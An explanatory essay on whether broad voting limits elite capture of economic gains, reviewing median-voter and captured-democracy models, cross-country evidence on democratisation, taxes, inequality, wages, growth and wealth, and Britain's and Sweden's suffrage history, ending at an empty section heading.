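# Does broad democratic participation limit elite capture of economic gains?

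## What elite capture is, and why votes might or might not limit it

Elite capture occurs when a small group uses its influence over public decisions to take more of a society's economic gains than it would get if all citizens had equal influence. Voting is the best-known proposed remedy. People of modest income outnumber the rich almost everywhere, so elections with equal votes for all adults should produce governments that tax high incomes, pay for schools and clinics, and refuse favours to the well connected. Alexis de Tocqueville linked the size of government to the spread of the vote as early as 1835. Yet inequality has grown in many countries that hold free elections, and economists still disagree about how much voting limits elite capture.

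An elite is a small group with far more wealth, office or organised force than the rest of the population. *Clarifying Elite Capture*, from the Pakistani research institute PIDE, gives high officials, industrialists, large landowners and senior professionals as examples, and adds that every society has such people. Elites are therefore easy to find, but capture is harder to identify because it is defined by comparison with the outcome that equal influence would have produced, which nobody observes. A tax cut for factory owners is capture if they bought it against the wishes of most citizens, but not if most citizens wanted it.

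Broad participation means that most adults can vote, do vote, and have their votes counted in contested elections. The legal right alone is not enough, because it gives little influence to a citizen who cannot read the ballot or whose landlord watches her fill it in.

That landlord illustrates the distinction between formal and informal power, on which most of the theory rests. Formal power (economists say "de jure") is what law and constitution assign, such as a vote or an office. Informal power ("de facto") comes from money, organisation, force or control of jobs and information, whatever the law says. Ordinary people have some informal power too, because they can withhold, or threaten to withhold, work, military service, taxes or obedience. This leverage is why advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most or all paid work as well as people and more cheaply, is relevant here, since workers can't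 exert pressure by striking if their work is no longer needed.

Elites can take an extra share of income through redistribution, meaning the taxes, transfers and public services that change who ends up with what. They can also take it through government policies that affect what people earn before tax. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) describes how the white minority in apartheid South Africa restricted the jobs and homes open to black Africans, partly to hold down their wages. Such policies can lower the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, but they would barely show up in a table of tax rates.

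### Income, wealth and control over policy

Arguments about elite capture often begin with a statistic about inequality, and it matters whether that statistic measures income or wealth. Income is what people receive in a year, and its inequality is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. Wealth is what people own, such as houses, shares and businesses, minus their debts. It is distributed much more unequally than income. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the top tenth of the world's earners receive more income than everyone else combined, while the top tenth of owners hold three quarters of all wealth and the poorer half of humanity holds 2%.

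Rich countries with more equal incomes do not tend to have more equal wealth. In *The Wealth Inequality of Nations*, Pfeffer and Waitkus (2021) compared 15 rich countries using harmonised household surveys and found no association between income inequality and wealth inequality, whether they measured inequality across the whole population or looked only at the share of the top 5%. Sweden is the standard example, with fairly equal incomes and very unequal wealth. The best predictor of a country's wealth inequality was who owns housing and how much they owe on it, which has more to do with mortgage markets than with oligarchs. However, the surveys largely miss the very richest people, who matter most to the study of elite capture.

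It is hard to tell from equal incomes alone how a country achieved them. Voters taxing the rich can't explain all of Sweden's equality, for example, because Swedish wages are already close together before tax. *Wage Compression Drives Nordic Income Equality* (NBER, 2025) reports that the variance of the logarithm of wages, a common measure of spread, is 0.086 in Sweden and 0.369 in the United States.

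Control over policy, meaning whose wishes governments carry out, is a separate matter and the hardest to measure. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of citizens supply most political donations in France and South Korea, but this is only partial evidence of influence, since a donation may not change policy. Political influence can also become more equal without incomes becoming more equal. The Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Inequality* (2025), a Stanford literature review, concludes roughly this, finding that democracy can reduce political inequality and expand public services without reliably reducing economic inequality.

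### The median-voter model

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, set out the standard version of the argument that votes limit elite capture. In their model, the government only taxes everyone's earnings at the same rate and returns the proceeds in equal lump sums, so people who earn less than the average gain and people who earn more lose. Taxes discourage work, so the poor don't vote for a rate of 100%. As the rate rises, people work less, some stop altogether, and there is less to share. Each voter therefore has a favourite rate, which falls as the voter's income rises.

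When favourite rates line up along a single scale like this, the median voter, with half the other voters richer and half poorer, decides the outcome. If someone proposes a rate above her favourite, it loses because she and everyone richer vote against it. A rate below her favourite also loses, because she and everyone poorer vote against it.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a simplified version that fits on one line. If τ is the tax rate, *y* a person's own income and *ȳ* the average income, then

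income after tax = (1 − τ)*y* + τ*ȳ* − C(τ)*ȳ*

The first term is what she keeps of her own earnings and the second is her equal share of the revenue. The third is her share of the waste, where C(τ) is the fraction of average income that the tax destroys through lost work and avoidance.

Take five people with incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, so that the average is 10, and let the waste be half the squared rate, C(τ) = τ²/2. Small taxes then waste very little and large ones a good deal. A voter with income *y* ends up with (1 − τ)*y* + 10τ − 5τ². Pushing the rate up a little costs her *y*, brings in 10 and wastes 10τ, all multiplied by the size of the push. She wants to stop where these balance, at 10 − 10τ = *y*, or

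τ = 1 − *y*/10

and anyone with an income above 10 wants no tax at all.

If only the richest person votes, the tax rate is 0. If the richest three vote, the person with an income of 4 is in the middle and the rate is 60%. If all five vote, the person with an income of 3 is in the middle and the rate is 70%. At that rate, the tax raises 7 per person and wastes 2.45 of it, so each person receives 4.55. The richest person keeps 12 of the original 40 and, with the 4.55, ends up with 16.55.

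| Income before tax | Favourite rate | Income with a 70% tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.85 | +3.85 |
| 2 | 80% | 5.15 | +3.15 |
| 3 | 70% | 5.45 | +2.45 |
| 4 | 60% | 5.75 | +1.75 |
| 40 | 0% | 16.55 | −23.45 |

The Gini coefficient drops from 0.64 to about 0.25, and total income drops from 50 to 37.75. With incomes this unequal, the early extensions of the vote change the rate most. Going from one voter to three moves it by 60 points, and the last two voters add only 10.

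Meltzer and Richard drew two predictions from their model that are often confused. The first is that extending the vote to poorer people raises taxes and redistribution. The second is that redistribution grows as average income rises relative to the deciding voter's income, which readers tend to shorten to "more inequality, more redistribution". Acemoglu and colleagues show that the model implies the first prediction but not the shortened version of the second. Suppose one society has incomes of 2, 3 and 7, and another has incomes of 0, 4 and 8. Both average 4. With the same tax cost as before, the median voter, who decides the tax rate, chooses 25% in the first society. In the second, she chooses zero because she already earns the average and has nothing to gain from redistribution, even though her society is more unequal and includes someone with no income.

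Tests of the second prediction have had mixed results. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, reports that data from American states contradict it, and adds capital income, which Meltzer and Richard had left out, to the model. *On the Size of US Government* fits a version of the model that runs over many years to postwar American data and predicts total transfers quite close to the real figure. These results are compatible, because a model can predict the national total well and still be wrong about why one state spends more than another.

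### Why inequality does not prove capture

In the society with incomes of 0, 4 and 8, everyone voted, every vote counted, and the majority chose no tax, so the outcome was not elite capture. Real electorates have further reasons for choosing low taxes. Poor people may expect to be rich later and vote with that in mind. They may also think that effort pays and that the rich have mostly earned their money. Some economists argue that such beliefs sustain themselves, so that two similar countries could settle permanently on different tax levels, one high and one low.

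Voters also care about things other than money. In a model by the economist John Roemer, the right-wing party opposes redistribution and is also Catholic, so a poor Catholic may vote for it despite its tax policy. Ethnic divisions can have the same effect when people don't want to pay for benefits that go to another group. The rich benefit from these votes even if they did nothing to influence them. The case is different if they did, for example by buying newspapers to promote religion.

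Public anger is also a poor guide. Meltzer and Richard observed that nearly everyone in their model dislikes the result. In the five-person example, only the person with an income of 3 gets the tax rate she wants; two people want a higher rate and two want a lower one. Even if all citizens had equal influence over the tax system, a poll could show that 80% of them were unhappy with it.

The World Inequality Lab concludes in its report that inequality is a political choice. That may well be true, but it leaves open whose choice it was, which is the question here. A fall in inequality does not prove that the public is in charge either, because dictators sometimes redistribute to protect themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the Shah of Iran, whose land reform of the 1960s helped free him from the landed elite.

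### Captured democracy

The median-voter model assumes that formal political power determines policy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, dropped that assumption. They argued that when the vote spreads, an elite loses formal power and so has a reason to invest more in informal power, by lobbying, financing parties, winning over the local police or hiring armed men. This extra spending may offset some or all of what the new voters gained. They use the term "captured democracy" for a system in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the elite.

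Acemoglu and colleagues give a simplified version in their later survey. Once more people can vote, the elite can pay a fixed price, Γ, to control what every party offers. If it pays, it gets the tax rate it prefers; otherwise, the majority gets the rate it wants. The elite pays whenever Γ is less than what the majority's tax would cost it.

In the five-person example, the richest person has more reason to pay for influence than the other four combined. The richest person loses 23.45 from the 70% tax, so it is worth paying any price below that to prevent it. At a price of 20, the richest person ends up with 20, compared with 16.55 under the tax. The other four together gain only 11.2 from the tax, and none of them gains more than 3.85. Even if they pooled their whole gain to fight back, they could raise less than half of what the richest person stands to lose.

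Part of this gap follows from the model's assumption that taxation wastes something, so the losers always lose more than the winners gain, here by 12.25. The rest of the problem is practical, because one person can spend 20 without consulting anyone, while four people have to agree on who pays. A larger elite has that difficulty too. In Acemoglu and Robinson's original model, each member of the elite decides separately how much to contribute, and the contributions have to add up to more under democracy than before, because the elite now has to overcome votes. Under some conditions they do, and the elite is then as likely to control policy after democratisation as before it.

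The four poorer people have a majority, and using it takes them almost no effort. The richest person can pay to get around that majority, but does better to accept the tax if an honest count, a secret ballot and an independent police force push the price above 23.45. On this reading, the model is less gloomy than its reputation, because it also explains the purpose of such protections.

Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* models how campaign money gives the rich influence over policy. Two parties compete for informed voters, who judge them partly on their policies, and uninformed voters, who respond to campaign spending. Only the rich have a lobby, which gives the parties money in return for friendlier platforms. If every voter were informed, money would win no votes and each party would aim at the average welfare of all citizens, which is close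 to the benchmark of equal influence in the definition of capture. As the share of uninformed voters grows, the parties give extra weight to the rich. This weight is also greater when more of the rich contribute to the lobby, rather than leaving it to others, and when one party is fairly sure of winning. Since political knowledge tends to rise with income and education, poverty and inequality make capture more likely in this model.

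An elite can also restrain a majority without winning it over. Researchers have argued that the Pinochet government in Chile wrote its constitution partly to limit redistribution after a return to democracy. Voters may avoid a party of the left because they fear a coup. Owners may move their capital abroad, which raises the waste C(τ) in the formula above. If the threat of flight doubled that waste in the five-person example, the median voter would want a rate of 35% instead of 70%. Whether this is capture is debatable. The owners have lobbied no one, and the voter has freely chosen the rate that is best for her, but that rate is lower because of the owners' behaviour.

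Higher taxes do not rule out capture either. An elite that cannot stop a tax may still influence how the money is spent, for example on elite universities instead of primary schools, and a government may spend the revenue on jobs for its supporters. Tax revenue is therefore only a rough measure of redistribution.

The theory's weakness is that it mainly predicts an absence of change, which can have many causes. Italy's 1912 reform greatly increased the number of voters but hardly changed which parties sat in parliament. Valentino Larcinese, who studied the reform, interprets this as a sign that the old elites kept control, but the result would look the same if the new voters had liked the old parties. To tell these explanations apart, one has to observe the informal power directly, by finding out who spent money, who threatened whom, and whether either increased after the reform.

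### Power for the middle class, and new markets

Even if the vote does shift power and nobody buys it back, the poor may not be the ones who receive it. In *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, Stigler (1970) attributed to the economist Aaron Director the claim that public spending mainly benefits the middle classes, while the poor and the rich bear much of the cost.

Acemoglu and colleagues turn this into a model by letting the government make payments to the middle class alone. In a hypothetical society, 35% of people are poor and earn 1, 60% are middle class and earn 2, and 5% are rich and earn 8. The middle class has a majority, so with the same tax cost as before, it picks a tax rate of about 38% and pays itself all the proceeds. Middle incomes rise from 2 to about 2.24. The rich fall from 8 to about 4.9, and the poor, who pay the tax and get nothing back, fall from 1 to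 about 0.62. Democracy has sharply reduced the incomes of the rich, yet the Gini coefficient rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28. If the rich had started out much richer, the same policy would have lowered the Gini.

American evidence supports the idea that redistribution favors the middle. In *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024) used a quarter-century of state data to study what happens when one fifth of the population loses market income to another. To isolate cause and effect, they used shocks that state tax policy could not have produced, such as swings in world commodity prices. Taxes and transfers cushioned these shifts most for the middle fifth and less for the groups on either side, and it made little difference which party was in power. This result is consistent with both Director's Law and the ordinary median-voter model, so it can't be used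 to choose between them. Boskin and colleagues also cite a cross-country study by Marechal and co-authors, which concluded that the preferences of lower social groups count most.

The poor can do well under middle-class rule if the middle class wants policies that also help the poor. Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) found that whether the poor keep up with the middle class depends mainly on middle-class demand for insurance and public goods. A middle class that worries about illness and unemployment will vote for programmes that also cover the poor, but it has less reason to if it insures itself privately. Elkjaer and Iversen suspect that the two groups' shared interest in such programmes has weakened.

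Director's Law doesn't explain the very top of the distribution well. Acemoglu and his co-authors conceded on VoxEU, an economics website, that the very rich in the United States have pulled away from the middle class as well as from the poor. A middle class that was voting itself money would hardly have let that happen, so there must be another explanation.

Ending elite capture can also raise inequality. Under apartheid, the law kept most black South Africans in low-skilled manual work, where wages were low and similar. Imagine four workers who each earn 2 under such a ban. Once it ends, they might earn 3, 4, 6 and 12. All four are better off and the old elite has lost its privilege, but the workers' incomes are much less equal. Inequality did rise in South Africa in the 1990s, as it did in the former Soviet countries after communism, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this mechanism explains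 at least part of the increase. Anyone who used the Gini coefficient to measure capture would wrongly conclude that capture had increased in such a case.

### How researchers isolate the effect of the vote

Comparing democracies with dictatorships at a single date gives weak evidence of what democracy does, because the two groups also differ in wealth, schooling and history. In a panel comparison, researchers follow the same countries over many years and measure whether taxes or inequality changed after a country became democratic, relative to countries whose political system stayed the same. Allowing each country its own permanent level (a "country fixed effect") removes the effects of lasting traits, such as geography or colonial past, and allowing each year its own level removes worldwide shocks. Using this method, Acemoglu and colleagues found that tax revenue rises after democratisation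 while inequality shows no robust fall. The method fails if something else that affects the outcome changes at the same time. For example, an economic crisis might both topple a dictator and change the distribution of income, so they do not present their estimates as causal. Stronger evidence of cause and effect comes from a natural experiment, a real event that changes one thing for some people or places and not for comparable others. Suppose a simpler ballot reaches some districts one election earlier than their neighbours, for reasons unrelated to local politics. If health spending then rises by 8% in the early districts and by 3% in the others, the ballot's estimated effect is the difference, 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that spending would have grown equally in both sets of districts without the reform, which researchers check by looking at whether it did so in the years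 before.

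## Countries that became democratic after 1960

The share of independent countries that were democracies rose from 31.5% in 1960 to 64.1% in 2010, according to *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019). Over those fifty years, there were 122 transitions to democracy and 71 back to dictatorship. These transitions make the period the broadest test of whether elections limit what an elite can take, though not the most precise.

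Acemoglu and the same three colleagues had already used this history in their 2013 survey, the source of several of the models above. They followed 184 countries from 1960, or from independence if that came later, and compared taxes, schooling and inequality before and after each change of system. They classed each country as a democracy or not in each year. To count as a democracy, a country generally needed a rating of at least "partially free" from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights, and a positive score on Polity, an academic index of how open and competitive a country's politics is. Argentina, for example, counts as a democracy from 1973, as a dictatorship after the coup of 1976, and as a democracy again from 1983.

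A yes-or-no measure of democracy ignores small and often meaningless changes in the indices, but a country can count as democratic without broad participation. Bangladesh and Nepal are both classed as democracies in 2010, although the economists note that both still struggled with corruption and with politicians who traded favours for votes. A country where landlords fill in their tenants' ballots could also be classed as a democracy. The measured effect of democracy is therefore probably weaker than the effect of freely cast votes.

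### Taxes and schooling

The main estimates use data in five-year steps, in an equation of roughly this form:

outcome now = ρ × outcome five years ago + γ × democracy five years ago + country effect + period effect

The democracy variable is 1 if a country is democratic and 0 if it is not. γ is the change that follows within five years of becoming a democracy, and ρ is the fraction of any change that carries over into the next five years. The equation also includes past income per head, because economic conditions influence when countries change their political system. If a country stays democratic, the effect builds toward γ/(1 − ρ). For tax revenue as a share of GDP, γ is 11.7% and ρ is 0.27, so the long-run effect is 11.7%/0.73, or about 16%.

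This is 16% of the existing tax share, not 16% of GDP. A government that used to collect 15% of GDP in taxes would end up collecting about 17.4%.

The result holds up fairly well. The tax share shows no unusual movement before countries democratise, then climbs for about 15 years. The main long-run estimates range from 15% to 26%, although one narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Controlling for wars, social unrest or education makes little difference.

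Revenue might rise under a new government because voters demanded higher tax rates or because the government collects existing taxes better. Economists call the ability to collect taxes and deliver services "state capacity". A higher tax share could reflect either greater state capacity or more generous policy, and the share alone can't distinguish between them.

The schooling results are more direct evidence of a wider benefit. Secondary enrolment rises after democratisation, by 68% in the long run in one estimate. That figure is very imprecise, and other methods produce quite different figures, so the direction of the change is much more reliable than its size.

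Workers also leave farming faster, possibly because elites lose a way to capture economic gains without using taxes. Many undemocratic farming societies restrict movement out of the countryside so that landowners have plenty of cheap labour. In parts of rural Africa, people who leave a chief's territory lose their right to land there. Wages can rise when political power spreads to people who gain from lifting such barriers.

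### Income inequality

Acemoglu and colleagues found no robust effect of democracy on income inequality, but that doesn't show there is no effect. In one of their estimates, the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and transfers, on a scale from 0 to 100, falls by 2 points within five years and by about 3 in the long run. The margin of error around the five-year figure runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1. The data therefore can't rule out a fall of 5 points, which would matter a great deal to the people concerned.

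The average may also combine rises in some countries with falls in others. Inequality tended to rise after democratisation where a few people owned most of the land. The estimates imply that democratisation would raise the after-tax Gini by 0.7 to 2.4 points in Myanmar, which had the most unequal landholding of any dictatorship in the sample. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret this pattern as partial capture by landowners. Tax revenue grew almost as much where landholding was unequal as elsewhere, so if landowners did protect themselves, they probably did it mainly by means other than limiting taxes, such as keeping rural workers from leaving.

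This interpretation is plausible but incomplete, because the simple form of the captured-democracy model predicts that inequality stays the same, not that it rises. To explain a rise, the economists suggest that democracy opened new markets, which increased inequality, while the landed elite blocked the taxes that would have offset the increase. They also acknowledge that countries with unequal landholding differ from others in many ways.

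Inequality also rose more after democratisation in countries that had already moved away from farming. Where the non-farm share of employment in 1968 was 10 percentage points above the average, democratisation raised the after-tax Gini within five years by 1 to 1.6 points more than it did at the average share. Taxes increased just as much in these countries. The economists therefore attribute the difference to newly opened jobs and businesses like those in the South African example above, because these are more common in cities than in villages.

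Another pattern fits Director's Law. In countries where the poor had incomes close to those of the middle class, democratisation raised inequality after taxes and transfers but not before them, and tax revenue rose more. The median-voter model does not predict this pattern, but it would make sense if the middle class were taxing the poor as well as the rich. However, the economists also tested whether ethnic divisions, types of agriculture, social unrest and constitutional limits on redistribution mattered, and found few robust effects. With this many tests, a few influences may appear to matter by chance.

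Timing could explain some of the confusion. The Democracy Action Lab review of December 2025 cites work by Giovanni Carbone, who found that inequality tends to rise during a transition and fall later if democracy lasts. Averaging over young and old democracies could then hide both changes.

### The quality of the inequality data

Several early studies found that democracy reduces inequality, and many of them relied on a World Bank dataset from 1996. *Does Democracy Reduce Economic Inequality?* (2010) repeated such tests with a larger, revised dataset and found no relationship. A few unusual observations, notably for Argentina, had contributed to the earlier result.

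Gini coefficients from different surveys are often not comparable because some surveys record income before tax, some income after tax, and others household spending. To correct for this, the compilers recommended adding 6.6 points to a Gini based on spending and 3 points to one based on income after tax. Both corrections are larger than the 2-point effect that Acemoglu and colleagues were trying to detect. Even top-rated surveys of the same country give different results, with Ginis ranging from 53.2 to 55.6 across three surveys of Mexico in 2000.

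If these errors were random, they would mainly make the estimates less precise, but errors that depend on the political system can bias them. The Democracy Action Lab warns that more democratic countries may collect better data. For example, a dictatorship that keeps survey teams out of its poorest regions will look more equal than it is. If a new government lets the teams in, measured inequality will rise even if nobody's income has changed.

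### Do extreme distributions move towards the middle?

Dorsch and Maarek (2019), in *Democratization and the Conditional Dynamics of Income Distribution*, argued that democratization has an average effect on inequality close to zero because dictatorships begin with such different levels of it. Some dictatorships rely on the support of a rich few, while others, such as communist governments, rely on poorer groups. Democracy gives influence to whoever the old regime left out, so it should reduce inequality in very unequal dictatorships and increase it in very equal ones.

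They tested this by letting the effect of democracy depend on the Gini coefficient before the transition, *G*. The results in the working version, Dorsch and Maarek (2017), imply that

long-run change in the Gini = (1.35 − 0.0351*G*)/0.105

Democratization would raise the Gini coefficient by nearly 4 points in a relatively equal dictatorship with a Gini of 27, and lower it by nearly 7 in an unequal one with a Gini of 59. The effect changes from an increase to a decrease at a starting Gini of about 38.5. Dictatorships in the data had an average Gini of about 41, close to that point, so estimating only the average effect gives a result near zero.

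Individual countries vary a good deal around this pattern. The table compares inequality before selected transitions (five years before, where possible) with inequality ten years after.

| Country and year of transition | Gini before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1989 | 21.5 | +8.7 |
| Poland, 1989 | 24.9 | +4.6 |
| South Korea, 1987 | 35.9 | −6.2 |
| Chile, 1989 | 51.2 | +1.1 |
| Brazil, 1985 | 55.1 | −3.8 |
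| Malawi, 1994 | 58.7 | −18.4 |

Inequality before taxes and transfers changed about as much as inequality after them, so taxing the rich and paying the poor can't have been the main cause. Dorsch and Maarek found that equal countries freed their markets after democratising, while unequal ones invested more in state capacity and in public services that help the poor. We would expect the pattern in unequal countries if elections limited elite capture. The rise in inequality in equal countries doesn't show the opposite, since new markets can raise inequality without elite capture.

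Bad data can also produce a movement towards the middle. If a survey overstates a country's inequality, the next one will probably show a lower figure, whatever the government does. Malawi's fall of 18 points in about 15 years is so large that a change in the surveys may explain part of it. Dorsch and Maarek ran placebo tests to check that they were not picking up a general drift towards the average. But they relied mainly on yearly figures from a database whose values Acemoglu and colleagues describe as five-year moving averages, unsuitable for yearly analysis. An appendix repeats the analysis in five-year steps.

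Reverse causation is a separate difficulty, since inequality may influence whether and when a country democratises. Acemoglu and colleagues observed that inequality rose temporarily just before transitions, so part of any later fall might be a return to its usual level. They also point out that elites may block the transitions that would redistribute most. Researchers would then be able to study only the transitions that elites tolerated, and the data would understate how much elections can redistribute where elites cannot block democratisation.

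Dorsch and Maarek tried to solve this problem by using transitions in neighbouring countries. Transitions tend to come in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s. If ten countries in a region start out as dictatorships, the share of nine that have since become democratic helps to predict whether the tenth will too. The tenth country's inequality should have little influence on whether the others democratise, so researchers can use the neighbours' transitions to isolate changes that domestic inequality did not cause. The estimates from this method are similar to those made without it, or somewhat larger. The method would fail if a wave also brought something else that changes incomes. The fall of communism, for example, brought market reform along with elections, but the results barely changed when Dorsch and Maarek left out the formerly communist countries.

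### Wages

If democracy changes incomes mainly before tax, its effect should be visible in wages. Dani Rodrik reported in *Democracies Pay Higher Wages* (1999) that manufacturing workers earn more in democracies than in dictatorships with similar productivity and income, and that labour receives a larger share of national income. This would be good evidence that political rights strengthen workers against employers.

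Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced the wage result with Rodrik's original data. Moving from the bottom of the Polity scale to the top raised wages by about 20%. With updated wage data, the effect was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant for two of the three measures of democracy.

They also found a timing problem. The wage data are five-year averages, and Rodrik averaged democracy over the same years. If wages rose in 1960 and a country became democratic in 1963, the averages for 1960 to 1964 would show higher wages together with more democracy, even though wages rose first. When they instead used the political system at the start of each period, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant, even in Rodrik's original data.

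The labour share is also an imperfect measure of equality. *Does Democracy Reduce Economic Inequality?* notes that it is typically higher in the United States and Britain than in other rich countries, even though neither is known for equal incomes. Labour income also includes the pay of top managers. Rodrik's finding may still be right for some countries, but it is too fragile to show that democracy generally shifts income from owners to workers.

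### Growth, and who receives it

Democracy could make most people better off by making the economy larger, without reducing anyone's share. Many economists used to doubt that democracy increases growth. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in their growth paper that earlier studies had overlooked how often countries democratise during an economic slump. Simply comparing these countries with others mixes the effect of democracy with the effects of the slump and the recovery.

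They dealt with the slump in three ways, and the results agree reasonably well:

- They estimated GDP per head from its own values in the previous four years, together with democracy, country effects and year effects. Becoming a democracy adds about 0.8% in the first year, and this accumulates to 21% in the long run, with a standard error of 7 percentage points.
- They compared countries that democratised with dictatorships whose GDP had followed a similar recent path. GDP per head ended up 20–25% higher in the new democracies.
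- They used regional waves of democratisation, the approach that Dorsch and Maarek later borrowed. This gave an increase of about 25% over 25 years.

Investment, schooling and health care also improved after transitions, which may explain part of the growth.

The main criticism is of the assumption that democracy has the same effect everywhere. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same data but estimated a separate effect for each country, and used countries that never democratised to account for worldwide shocks. The average gain was about 10%, half the earlier figure or less. He found that the estimate based on regional waves lost statistical significance when he dropped 3–7% of the observations, while his own remained significant until he had dropped about a third. Half of the spells of democracy in his sample had lasted no more than 12 years,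 so any long-run estimate is partly an extrapolation from short spells.

*Does democracy cause growth*, a statistical review that pooled estimates from published and unpublished studies, found no sign of selective publishing, so this does not seem to explain the positive results. Some positive effect is therefore likely, but 20% looks like an optimistic estimate.

Even a gain of 20% would not show whether elites had captured the benefits of growth. If the five people in the earlier example, with incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, each became 20% richer, the poorest would gain 0.2 and the richest 8, and the Gini coefficient would not change. But growth does give governments more to spend. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and collects 15 in taxes. If GDP grew by 20% and the tax share rose by 16%, from 15% to 17.4% of GDP, the country would collect about 21, or 39% more. The poor could gain a lot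 from the better schools and clinics this revenue paid for, even if the rich kept their share of private income.

### Wealth and land

An elite's power often rests on what it owns, so wealth may be a better test than income. In *Wealth Inequality and Democracy*, Scheve and Stasavage (2017) studied the share of wealth held by the richest 1% in 11 countries between 1900 and 2010. They found no significant link between competitive elections and that share five or thirty years later. An earlier example is France, which became a stable democracy with universal male suffrage after 1870. The top 1%'s share of wealth there did not fall over the next two decades, and then it rose, reaching 60% in 1910.

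The statistical result is less decisive than it sounds. The 11 countries are all rich today, and among the independent ones with data for 1900, only Denmark and Sweden did not yet have competitive elections. The data therefore include few changes of political system, and none from the countries that democratised after 1960. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall of 1.5 percentage points within five years, which would build up to about 12 points in the long run because wealth shares change slowly. Scheve and Stasavage also acknowledge that wealth inequality might have influenced which countries became democratic.

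Their evidence on policy helps explain why the rich kept so much. Taxes on inheritance and capital income are associated with lower top wealth shares, but democracies have not taxed wealth more heavily than other countries. Elite capture may be one reason, and the beliefs about fairness and the religious loyalties described earlier may be others. In nineteenth-century Europe, conflict over the role of the church delayed public schooling, which spreads wealth in the long run. Countries with a state religion introduced compulsory schooling about 30 years earlier than those without one.

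Scheve and Stasavage doubt some claims about elite capture, including that governments avoided taxing the rich because the rich might move their money abroad. If that were the reason, countries that restrict the movement of capital should have kept higher top tax rates, but Scheve and Stasavage found no evidence that these countries did.

Land reform is the clearest example of dictatorships redistributing more than democracies. Scheve and Stasavage, using political scientist Michael Albertus's data on Latin America since 1930, found that dictatorships redistributed about 1% of all land in an average year and democracies 0.38%. Over 20 years, that would add up to about 20% and 8%. Most countries redistributed no land in most years, so these averages reflect a small number of large reforms. They also don't adjust for other differences between the countries and periods.

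Albertus argues that land reform depends less on elections than on whether the rulers have fallen out with the landowners. Peru's military government, for instance, carried out a large reform in the early 1970s. A general who no longer needs the landowners' support can take their estates by decree. An elected government usually has to go through a legislature and courts that landowners or their allies may have helped design.

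### Constitutions written by outgoing elites

Albertus and the political scientist Victor Menaldo have extended this argument to democracy in general. They argue that many dictatorships end in a negotiated exit, with the old elite writing the constitution before it gives up office. It can reserve seats for its own appointees, write electoral rules that favour its supporters, or require very large majorities to change property law. The new democracy then holds real elections, but voters can't easily change the policies that matter most to the elite. Albertus and Menaldo conclude that these democracies redistribute less than those that begin with a constitution of their own.

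In the five-person example, the 70% tax left the richest person with 16.55. If the constitution caps the rate at 30%, the median voter chooses 30%, and the richest person keeps 30.55. The elite spends less to get such a cap than it spends on influence in the captured-democracy model, because it secures the cap while it still holds formal power, and the burden of removing it falls on later majorities.

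Chile under the Pinochet constitution is the standard example. In Dorsch and Maarek's data, the Gini fell by about 4 points on average in countries that had been as unequal as Chile, but rose by 1 in Chile. Writers since James Madison have similarly described the American constitution as a barrier to redistribution, and Dasgupta (2013) argued that India's helped elites keep control of land reform.

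The broader evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues found no robust result for constitutional limits on redistribution, although a constitution may protect an elite through its electoral rules without mentioning taxes. Eberhardt found no sign that transitions run by the old elite lead to slower growth. This is compatible with Albertus and Menaldo's account, because an elite that has protected its share gains from a larger economy. The effect of a constitution is also hard to separate from the influence of the people who wrote it. An elite strong enough to dictate the terms of its exit will usually keep its money, land and allies in the army, and it might have limited redistribution under any constitution.

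## Britain and Sweden: the widening of the vote and the world wars

Elites in Britain and Sweden widened the vote in stages over roughly a century, usually while they still controlled parliament. Both countries later taxed the rich heavily and built large welfare states. The wider vote may have limited elite capture in this way, but its effect is hard to separate from those of war and revolution. The biggest extensions came in 1918, at the end of a world war and amid revolutions in Russia and Germany, and these events could have changed taxes and spending whoever had the vote.

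### Who could vote

Before 1832, most of the new industrial cities had no member of parliament, and landowners effectively chose the members for many small towns. The Great Reform Act of 1832 moved seats to the cities and gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) reports that the Act raised the electorate from 2–3% to 4–6% of the English population. The 1867 Act added many urban workers and the 1884 Act many rural ones. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

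| Reform | People who could vote | Rough share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 813,000 | 7% |
| 1867 | 2.5 million | 16% |
| 1884 | about 5 million | 28% |
| 1918 | about 21 million | 75% |
| 1928 | about 29 million | nearly all |

Britain had nothing like broad participation before 1918. The nineteenth-century shares assume that about half the population was adult, and they overstate how many people could vote freely. After the 1832 Reform Act, 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters each. Voters declared their choice in public until 1872, so a landlord could easily check how his tenants voted.

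Sweden began widening the vote later than Britain and gave more votes to people with more money. Only about a fifth of adult men met the property or income requirement to vote for the lower chamber of the parliament created in 1866. In local elections, which also determined the make-up of the upper chamber, a person's votes increased with the local tax he paid. In the five-person example, if everyone pays the same rate of income tax and votes are proportional to tax, the person with an income of 40 pays 80% of the tax and casts 80% of the votes. He can set the tax rate at zero, whereas an equal vote would set it at 70%.

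Later rules capped the number of votes one person could cast, and a 1909 reform gave most adult men a vote for the lower chamber, but the Conservatives kept weighted voting for the upper chamber until a 1918 reform gave men and women equal votes. In *The Evolution of Popular Politics in Nineteenth Century Sweden*, Bengtsson notes that few Swedes could vote in the late nineteenth century by western European standards, and few took part in politics. Sweden's equality is therefore not simply the product of an old democratic tradition.

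### The threat of revolt

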